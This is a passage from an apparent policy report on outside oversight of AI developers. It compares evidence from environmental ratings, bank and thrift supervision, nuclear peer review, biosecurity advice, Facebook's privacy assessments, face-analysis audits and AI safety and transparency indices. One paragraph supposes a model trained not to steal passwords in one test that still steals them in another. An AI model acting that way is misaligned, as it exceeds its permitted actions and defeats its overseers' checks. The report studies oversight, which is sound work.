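Unlike a press release about one inspection, a rating compares many companies on the same scale, which is closer to what critics of AI companies do when they score safety frameworks. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied environmental ratings by KLD Research & Analytics, a firm that advised investors on social responsibility. KLD had expanded the range of companies it rated, so many companies were rated without having asked to be. An earlier version, *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007), covered more than 650 US firms.

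Firms with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other firms did. The improvement was greatest among firms that could improve cheaply and, according to Boston College's *How firms respond to being rated*, among firms in highly regulated industries. Firms in those industries may have expected a better record to help them with their regulators. The firms had no control over KLD's expansion, but the ratings were not random, because the firms that received poor ones already differed from the rest.

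Sharkey and Bromley (2015) tracked companies' toxic emissions to study how ratings affect a company's peers. Companies without a rating also changed their behaviour as KLD rated more of their competitors, but only in highly regulated industries. Chicago Booth, summarising the research, adds that companies responded to being rated, whatever rating they received.

*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study with a contrary result. After KLD issued some of its first ratings in the early 1990s, firms that received a favourable rating performed worse. Ratings could therefore push low-rated firms to improve while letting high-rated firms relax, and an average across all firms would hide both effects.

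The bad marks were also more informative than the good ones. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel compared KLD's ratings with actual pollution and found that its "concerns" summarised a firm's past record fairly well. Firms with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break more rules. KLD's "strengths" predicted neither pollution nor violations. A company can gain a strength by adopting a policy or starting a programme, which is easier than removing a concern based on measured emissions.

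### When the supervisors left

An office move in the United States in 1983 came close to being an experiment in withdrawing supervision from hundreds of banks. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent mostly for homes. Regional Federal Home Loan Banks employed supervisors who visited thrifts, judged the quality of their loans and pressed their boards to correct problems. That September, the regional bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved at short notice from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled at most three thrifts.

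The rules on what a thrift could do stayed the same, so *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) could measure the effect of supervision beyond that of the rules. It compared federally chartered thrifts in the region with those elsewhere, before and after the move. Its main measure was the share of a thrift's assets in commercial property, land and construction loans, and certain subsidiaries. Congress had only recently let thrifts into much of this business, and most of their managers had little experience of it.

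With controls for local conditions, that share rose an average of about 3.5 percentage points more in the affected region than elsewhere after the move. By the end of 1985 the gap exceeded 7 points. It stopped growing in early 1986, when the other regions sent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week effort. Over the same period the unsupervised thrifts grew 15% to 21% more than the others.

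An outsider relying on the affected thrifts' reported capital ratios, however, would have concluded that they were becoming safer. The capital ratio measures a bank's cushion against losses, and theirs rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points relative to other thrifts. But they had added items such as goodwill and deferred losses to their capital, which are of little use when loans go bad. Without such items, the ratio fell by about one point.

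Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 extra thrift failures and cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. These estimates are rougher than the loan figures because they calculated them from the extra risks the thrifts took and how such risks affected failure rates elsewhere. Failures in the region also cost more, partly because insolvent thrifts stayed open longer and buyers took on fewer of their loans.

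The pattern also appears when the comparison is only between Arkansas and Missouri, neither of which produced much oil. This makes it harder to attribute the pattern to the falling oil price, even though Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Commercial banks in the same region, which had different supervisors, did not shift into risky property. Manela (2018), discussing *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, explains that such studies are generally difficult because riskier banks may attract more supervision, and a weak economy can raise risk while reducing supervision. The office's move largely avoids the first problem, because officials made it for better transport links and not because of anything the thrifts had done. The evidence still comes from only one region in one unusual decade.

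Other evidence on banks mostly agrees. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that US banks that received more supervisory attention held less risky loans, without growing more slowly or earning less. But Kandrac and Schlusche cite a 2014 study by Agarwal and colleagues that found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient regulators were. The published version of Kandrac and Schlusche's own work, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), keeps the main findings. Examiners went through the thrifts' books, while supervisors had the authority to confront boards. The move reduced both kinds of work, so the results cannot show whether the thrifts took more risk because fewer examiners checked their books or because fewer supervisors could confront their boards.

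### Deadlines for fixing software

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and publish the details later. Many set a deadline and publish when it expires, whether or not a fix exists. Publication warns customers but also informs attackers, so it hurts a company that has no fix ready.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested whether companies fix software flaws faster once the flaws are made public. They used records from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of flaws, and from the security site SecurityFocus. Companies were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment if the flaw was public. For example, if a company had a 2% chance of releasing a fix on any given day, half of its fixes would take more than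 about 34 days. At 5% a day, half would take more than about two weeks. The researchers did not choose which flaws became public, and companies also fixed severe flaws faster, so some of the difference may come from the flaws themselves.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. Its review published in 2022 covered 376 flaws it had reported under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. Companies had fixed 351 (93%) and declined to fix 14. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021, when only one flaw went past both the deadline and a 14-day grace period. Linux developers took 25 days on average, while Microsoft took 83.

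These figures have no comparison group. Software companies may have become faster at fixing flaws for other reasons, and they may prioritize Project Zero's reports because they know it will publish. That would be good evidence that the deadline works, but it would make the figures a poor guide to how quickly the same companies fix flaws that less prominent researchers report.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which company and product are affected and when the deadline expires, but not the technical details. This is close to the public notice that Charnock and colleagues considered for AI reviews, except that Project Zero also announces when the details will follow.

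### Carrying the results over to AI developers

Repeat testing is probably the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model. In one respect this is easier than rechecking a factory, because a stored model stays the same, while a factory's pollution can change between the two visits. Deciding what counts as accuracy is harder. In Gujarat, the colleges and the auditors measured the same chemicals with the same methods against a legal limit. Two honest AI evaluators can use different prompts and tools and reach different conclusions about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Paying them to agree might just teach them to miss the same problems.

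The results in Gujarat suggest that the proposed compulsory fund for AI evaluators would improve their reports more reliably than it would improve developers' conduct. Factories there cut pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them severely, and the ratings studies also found stronger responses in highly regulated industries. If nobody is ready to act on a bad report about an AI model, better incentives may lead evaluators to describe a risk honestly while the developer continues to take it.

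The publicity result is more likely to hold without a regulator, because employers seem to have feared their own workers. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but the competition to hire them may give them similar leverage. Publicity would work only if they cared about the finding, and many have a financial stake in their employer's success. One press release would also replace far fewer inspections. The 2017 figure of 40 came from about 20 inspected neighbours, each of which improved about twice as much as an inspection would have improved it. With five rival developers instead of 20 neighbours, the same effect would equal ten inspections.

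Ratings seem to prompt the improvements that cost least. An AI company with a poor score might therefore publish a missing policy within weeks and still refuse to delay a profitable release. If the rating counts both publishing a policy and delaying a release as improvements, the company's score will rise by more than its models' safety does. KLD's experience suggests that raters should give more weight to measured failures than to announced policies.

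Disclosure deadlines work for software partly because researchers can often find flaws without the company's help and don't need anyone's permission to publish them. An AI evaluator with privileged access usually works under a contract, and the developer often has a right to redact what it publishes. Fixes are also less certain for AI models. A software company can usually repair a specific error and check that it is gone, but a developer that trains a model not to steal passwords in one test may find it stealing them in another. Ninety days might be long enough to add monitoring or restrict what the model can do, but too short to change how it behaves. If the finding is itself dangerous, such as a reliable way to get weapons advice from a model, publishing it on a fixed date could do more harm than the delay the deadline is meant to prevent.

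It would be hard to test by experiment whether any of these measures work on AI developers, because there are so few developers. The Gujarat experiment included 473 factories. Suppose a government picked three of six AI developers at random for a new kind of audit. Even if all three audited companies then improved more than the other three, a useless audit would produce that result one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six.

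Rare disasters make the problem worse. If each of six developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and audits halved that chance, the probability of no catastrophe in ten years would be about 55% without the audits and 74% with them. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the audits had worked.

Researchers could get more observations by randomising inside a company, for example by choosing at random which of its internal uses of AI an outside team reviews. They would need the developer's consent, and the reviews might also affect the uses that weren't chosen. In Gujarat, auditors whose work had recently been checked began to report more accurately even at factories under the old system, so comparing those factories with the ones under the new system understates the benefit. Researchers could also track warning signs that appear long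 before a catastrophe, such as the thrifts' shift into risky property loans before they failed. Outsiders would need to measure these signs themselves, since the thrifts' own capital ratios improved while their real cushion against losses shrank.

Delay was also less dangerous with the thrifts. Their supervision lapsed for more than two years before the extra staff arrived, but the insurance fund could pay for the damage afterwards. A lapse that long at an AI developer would span several generations of models, and no fund could undo a catastrophe that one of them caused.

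## Expert oversight of banks, reactors, pathogens and Facebook

Large American banks have government examiners working in their offices year-round, and AI companies have begun to cite them as a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving outside evaluators lasting access close to that of employees. He wrote that the plan "has precedent in the banking industry". Three other outside bodies also offer lessons: an association of nuclear power companies that inspects its members, a panel of scientists that advises the US government on dangerous biology, and the accounting firm that checked Facebook's privacy controls.

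### Examiners inside the banks

Resident examiners from agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, read a bank's internal reports, question its staff and pick particular businesses to study in depth. They send the bank's board a list of faults to correct and give the bank a confidential rating. Supervisors can limit a bank's growth, order it to stop a line of business, force out its managers and, in extreme cases, close it, according to Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar at the University of Wyoming, in a CNBC article summarised in Ifeng Technology's *Anthropic Proposes "Bank-Style Supervision"* (2026).

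In the years before the 2008 crisis, examiners had access to the banks they supervised and powers over them, but several of those banks still came close to collapse. Beim (2014), a retired Columbia Business School professor, told the Senate that William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked him in late spring 2009 to study what had gone wrong. Beim interviewed the New York Fed's supervisors and wrote a 27-page report.

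According to Common Dreams (2014), Beim's report found that managers decided by consensus and put findings through layers of vetting that weakened them. Examiners kept quiet for fear of making a mistake or contradicting their superiors. Several people Beim interviewed thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference", which made them slower to look for problems and less forceful in following them up. One supervisor said he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014) adds that New York Fed officials asked Beim to remove the phrase "regulatory capture". ICBA represents small banks, which have long complained that supervisors go easy on large ones.

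The law entitled examiners to any document they wanted, but they depended on bankers to know which documents to ask for. Bloomberg News reports that examiners in the banks relied on good relationships to do their jobs and often believed a "non-confrontational style" would help. A banker who takes offence can answer every question correctly and still volunteer nothing, so the model of an evaluator who fears losing access applies even where nobody can remove the evaluator.

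Deference also affected which examinations took place. National Review, quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in 2009 a team of Federal Reserve experts recommended a full examination of JPMorgan's chief investment office. The New York Fed never carried it out. The office lost about $6 billion on derivatives in 2012. An examination in 2009 might have missed trades that came two or three years later, but supervisors would have learned from it how little they knew about the office.

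Concerns about the New York Fed's supervision continued after Beim's report. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former examiner, released secret recordings of meetings about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied her claim that it had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. Hockett (2014), a law professor who had worked in the New York Fed's legal department, told senators about possible shortcomings in how it had carried out the reforms that experts recommended after the crisis. Even deferential supervision can be much better than none, as the thrifts that lost their supervisors in 1983 showed.

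Anthropic's comparison is most accurate for access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR staff working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Like examiners, they can notice a problem long before a product reaches customers, but they need help from Anthropic's employees to understand what they see. They also face the same pressures that Beim described.

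The comparison is much weaker for authority. Hill points out that Amodei's evaluators can only investigate and report, and have no legal power to stop a model's training or release. A bank examiner can cite a regulation that a bank has broken, but frontier AI has no settled rules on which practices are forbidden or what should follow from a serious finding. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, told CNBC that evaluators can still force a company to make an informed decision. A company that has read a written warning cannot later claim it didn't know, but it can still release the model.

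Banking agencies generally move their lead examiners to a different bank after about five years, and a 2004 law requires senior examiners to wait a year before joining a bank they have recently supervised. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm audits at the University of California, Berkeley, said in the same CNBC article that METR had almost no obligation to rotate and had concentrated on Anthropic and OpenAI. Rotation would be awkward in AI because an evaluator who moved among a few rival developers would take each one's secrets to the next.

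A bank also cannot dismiss its examiners. SE Gyges's hostile commentary *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they do not "play nice".

The AI evaluators' only advantage over bank examiners is that they can publish their findings. Federal rules keep examiners' findings confidential, so the public usually learns of them only after a bank has failed or a regulator has taken formal action. METR publishes its conclusions, though Anthropic can redact some of the evidence. An evaluator without legal power may need a public audience more than an examiner does, so redaction may do more damage than it would in banking.

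### Reactor operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission blamed poor training and management as much as equipment, and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its members fund it, and they include every company that runs a nuclear plant in the United States.

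INPO sends a team of permanent staff and engineers on loan from other plants to each plant about every two years. The team spends around two weeks watching control-room shifts and maintenance work, then reports to the company's chief executive. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Companies have some reason to be frank with these teams, because the reports stay confidential and the visitors understand the work.

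*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) explains how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gained influence even though it cannot fine a company or close a reactor. Once a year, INPO gathered the chief executives and showed them how every company's plants had scored. An executive who had ignored his own engineers then had to face his peers. They cared about his scores because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against nuclear power and closed all their plants, which is the shared danger the book's title refers to.

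The companies' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires its members to belong to INPO and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can fine operators and shut reactors down, backs up both INPO and the insurer.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the influence of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO criticised the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years. The company promised improvements but made few. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO's president then told the company's board that its senior management was at fault and its recovery plan was inadequate. Early in 1988 the company's president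 resigned and its chairman retired. INPO's peer pressure succeeded only after the shutdown had made delay expensive for the company.

American reactors became more reliable, with the typical reactor going from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. INPO probably helped by spreading lessons between plants and pressing executives on their shutdown numbers. But the federal commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies improved their equipment and gained experience. No comparable group of American reactors operated without INPO, so nobody can separate its effect from the others.

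INPO's secrecy makes its work harder to judge. A public interest group sued for reports that INPO had given the federal commission, and in 1992 an appeals court let the commission withhold them, reasoning that companies might otherwise stop sharing such material voluntarily. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's visiting teams nor the federal inspectors stationed at the plant had caught it.

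Like the power companies, AI developers could all face harsh laws after a disaster caused by one of them. But most power companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so Philadelphia Electric lost no customers when it taught another company to run a reactor better. An AI developer that explains how it fixed a dangerous fault may give a competitor useful engineering knowledge. A club of developers could more easily share accounts of failures than details of how their best models work.

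### Advice on an experiment that had already succeeded

The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to advise it on biological research that others could misuse. The board's members, mostly scientists, cannot forbid an experiment or censor a paper.

In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the one in Wisconsin. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, though mild cases had probably gone uncounted. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for its opinion only after the teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

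In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals held the papers back while waiting for the government to propose a way to give those details to scientists who needed them. In January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year. Within weeks, the board had changed what both teams and two leading journals did, though it had no legal power over either team. It had this influence partly because the researchers depended on public funding, the journals did not want to be blamed for a pandemic, and newspapers around the world were covering the dispute.

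The government never found a workable way to share the details selectively. Freedom of information law made it hard to keep a restricted version private, and once a paper was no longer open research, export controls could apply to sending it abroad. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, attended largely by flu specialists, favoured publishing in full after a delay. The two teams revised their papers, and Fouchier's new version made clearer that ferrets had not died after catching his virus through the air.

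At the end of March the board reconsidered and voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared within three months. The Dutch government, which did have legal power over Fouchier, made him obtain an export licence before he could send his final version to *Science*.

Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to officials that the choice of agenda and speakers had steered the meeting towards its outcome. Officials rejected the charge. The different votes on the two papers suggest that members did weigh the evidence, since pressure to publish would have applied to both. The board's options had also changed since December, when it could recommend a restricted version and assume that the government would find a way to distribute it. By March, the realistic options were full publication or none.

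The board would have been most useful before the experiments, when experts could have asked whether the knowledge was worth the risk and which laboratory precautions the work required. It became involved only afterwards, when they could only discuss who should read about the results. On the day the board began its March meeting, the government issued a policy requiring agencies to look for dangerous research among the projects they were funding, so that questions could be raised earlier.

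Outsiders who examine a finished AI model can still influence more than who reads about it, unless the developer has already published the weights. If a body advises giving a dangerous model only to trusted users, someone has to work out in advance who qualifies and who will run the access system. The biosecurity board's original recommendation failed partly because nobody had done the equivalent work.

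### The assessments Facebook passed

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook of promising users privacy and then sharing their information. Facebook settled, and the final order, issued in 2012, required the company to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for twenty years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, but the FTC had to approve the choice.

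While the order was in force, about 270,000 people used a personality quiz app built by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. The app also collected information about their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's later estimate, and Kogan passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The *Guardian* reported on the scheme in December 2015. Facebook removed the app and asked for the data to be deleted, but did not tell the affected users. PwC nevertheless concluded in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy, and the public copy of the assessment does not mention Cambridge Analytica.

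In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" Under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray explains how a company could pass such an assessment despite serious problems. The company largely defined the controls that the assessor would check, and the assessor could rely on statements from the company's management. Suppose a control requires staff to review every app that asks for users' data. An assessor might confirm that the reviews took place without asking whether an approved app could still collect information about millions of people who had never used it.

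Christina Ho, a former member of the US board that oversees company auditors, sees a similar danger for AI. She told CNBC that traditional audits often focus on whether a company follows proper processes, whereas an AI auditor has to test the system and its outputs. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to tell readers how much an auditor took on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception. Such a label on PwC's assessments would have shown readers that a pass did not prove users' data was safe.

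PwC did find one relevant weakness. In 2013 it saw only limited evidence that Facebook had checked how certain makers of phones and other devices handled users' data, but it still passed the programme as a whole. The FTC received this finding and had the power to act on it, but took no public action on it for five years. The public version of PwC's report left the finding out. It became widely known only in 2018, when Senator Ron Wyden, who had read the full text, described it and the *New York Times* reported it.

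The assessments required by the 2012 order gave little warning. Revelations by journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee in March 2018 led the FTC to investigate, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty. The new order requires the assessor to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on management's statements, and it lets the FTC remove the assessor. The 2012 order still gave outsiders strong legal leverage, because without it the FTC would have found it much harder to win a penalty of that size.

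### Access, authority, publication and independence

| Outside body | Access | Authority | Publication | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident bank examiners | Continuous, under law | Their agencies can restrict or close a bank | Mostly confidential | Government staff who rely on bankers' goodwill |
| INPO | Long visits about every two years | None of its own, but an insurer and a regulator stand behind it | Ratings go to chief executives, not the public | The industry owns and funds it |
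| Biosecurity board | Unpublished papers and official briefings | Advice only | Recommendations public | Scientists whom the government appoints |
| Facebook's assessor | Mostly what the company supplied | None of its own, but the FTC could enforce the order | Redacted versions | Facebook chose and paid it, with FTC approval |

The bank examiners had the most access and authority of the four bodies but did not reliably use either. INPO was the least independent on paper and published almost nothing, yet chief executives took its ratings seriously. They heard the ratings in person, could compare themselves with their peers and had a regulator to fear. Facebook also had a regulator to fear, but its assessor's tests gave the regulator little reason to act, and the regulator did not act on the one clear weakness reported to it.

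The four cases fit the explanation that influence requires a candid finding and an audience able to punish inaction, but they would fit other explanations too. Even if each of the four features in the table could only be strong or weak, there would be 16 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The organisations also differ in ways the table leaves out, such as how fast their technology changes and how visible their failures are.

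The choice of cases adds a further bias. Beim wrote his report because of a financial crisis, and few people would have read PwC's assessments without Cambridge Analytica. When an examiner talks a bank out of a reckless loan, there is no scandal to study, so famous cases probably make oversight look less effective than it is. Rees chose to study INPO because it seemed to have transformed an industry, so that case may make oversight look more effective than it is.

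A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. The New York Fed case shows that permanent access and strong legal powers do not guarantee candid findings, and the biosecurity board case shows that a purely advisory panel can sometimes stop publication for months. Cases can also show where to look for problems. Beim learned from interviews, after the damage was done, that findings had weakened as they passed through layers of managers. An AI evaluator could keep dated drafts of each report so a later reviewer could see which findings changed, who asked for the changes, and whether new evidence justified them.

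## How AI companies have responded to public audits, scores and open letters

Many critics of AI companies work without a contract, court order or official appointment. They test products that anyone can buy, score companies on information the companies publish, or sign open letters. Because this criticism is public, researchers can often date what a company did before and after it.

### A public audit of face-analysis software

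In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (which sells Face++) that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of members of parliament, balanced by gender and skin tone. All three services made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent the companies their results on 19 December 2017, and the *New York Times* reported them, naming the companies, on 9 February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each service's error rates on the groups it served worst and best.

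| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, and Microsoft and Megvii released theirs after about 190 days. IBM's version came only two weeks after the newspaper story, so its engineers probably started work when they learned that publication was coming, as software companies do when Project Zero gives them a deadline. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, which is the best evidence that it caused at least some of the improvement.

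The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested their services in 2017. Amazon's gap in 2018 was about as large as IBM's had been before the audit, as one would expect if naming a company makes it act. But Amazon may have started with a much larger gap and already closed part of it. Kairos was also under some pressure, since its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit. The study covered three named companies and two others, none of them chosen at random, so it can't show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

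IBM's response shows why outsiders should test a company's fixes themselves. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

The repairs may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that both Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps between demographic groups in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them, and suggested that audits may lead companies to fix only what auditors test. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested 189 programs on a different task, matching two photographs of the same person. It found false matches 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. IBM created another problem when it tried to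 improve its training data by using photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to police. Campaigners had cited the audit for two years by then, and it helps to explain why these products were a target. The mass protests under way over racism and policing explain the timing of the announcements.

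This audit was unusually effective because anyone could buy access to the services, each photograph had a known correct answer, customers could compare the companies directly, and better training data made the product more accurate for everyone. A finding that a model might help someone build a weapon has few of these advantages, and fixing it may make the model less useful to paying customers.

### Three years of transparency scores

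Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since October 2023. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, such as how much computing power it used to train its main model and whether it protects whistleblowers. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

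| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |

The researchers used only public information for the first edition. For the second, seven months later, they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, each of those companies disclosed new information on 16.6 questions, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. The index clearly prompted these disclosures, because the companies made them in reports written for it. Some of these disclosures were minor. For example, several companies gained points by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data.

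Cooperation fell in 2025, when the researchers approached 23 companies and only seven sent reports. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses. Anthropic did not write a report either, but it discussed its score with the researchers at length.

The average score fell to 41, but this overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure. The researchers had replaced 55 of the 100 questions and made others stricter, so a company that changed nothing could have lost points. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report. IBM and Writer, which sells models to businesses, improved their scores despite the stricter test.

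### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices as well as disclosure. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gather public evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in whichever of the index's six areas they know, and the institute averages the grades. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator.

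In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral all failed. Small changes in grade between editions mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

Changes in which companies answer the survey are easier to date than changes in their safety. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had taken part in the December 2025 edition, which the institute presented as a first. Five also answered in 2026, including Meta, but xAI, for the first time, did not. Answering can raise a company's grade, since participation is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement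 organised by the institute, which opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

Critics of such scores worry that companies will improve their paperwork without changing their products. Meta's grades partly support this concern. The company rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework. Yet Meta received only a D- for current harms, the area that relies most on real incidents and how models behave in tests. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which rank below Meta overall, both received a C- in that area. The comparison is imperfect because the area also covers privacy and military use, but the overall ranking alone does not show that Meta's strengths lay in other areas.

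Even the improvements in companies' published frameworks may be due more to law than to grades. The institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. It lists Google DeepMind's new coverage of harmful manipulation as progress, but Wan and colleagues point out that this addition matches a risk named in the EU's Code of Practice, which tells developers how they can comply with the AI Act.

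Companies have most clearly ignored the graders on pledges to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on this retreat, which brought the companies some bad publicity. But Anthropic kept first place in the ranking, and a ranking puts little pressure on a leader to improve when its closest rivals are retreating too.

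### What companies promised the White House

In spring 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what leading AI developers should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models. The survey measured opinions and doesn't show what any company did.

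That July, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing, protection of model weights and research on risks to society. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September.

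These scores measure companies' publicly visible actions, but only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company that protected its model weights well but said nothing about it would score zero for that commitment. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, and the average was 17%, the lowest of the eight. Other scores were too high. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but that included the half of the companies whose models produced neither. The average for the other half was 84%.

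Many of the commitments were also too vague to test. The two people who scored each company initially agreed only 76% of the time, partly because of phrases such as "advancing privacy". Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

A company can earn a high score for steps it would have taken without making the commitments. All 16 companies, for example, reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. Those agreements are probably better evidence of the commitments' influence, because they exposed the companies to scrutiny they could have avoided, but the two companies may have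 wanted a good relationship with the government anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, six months after making a commitment, what they did to meet it. A useful report would also say which of those steps the company had planned before it signed.

Public scoring seems to have filled in some of the missing information about weights. By 2025, 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index described how they protected model weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues say the index led some of them to make new disclosures. According to the detailed scores, two of the eight were IBM and AI21 Labs. Both let anyone download the weights of the models in question, so a reader can learn almost nothing about safety from their extra point.

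### Compulsory publication without enforcement

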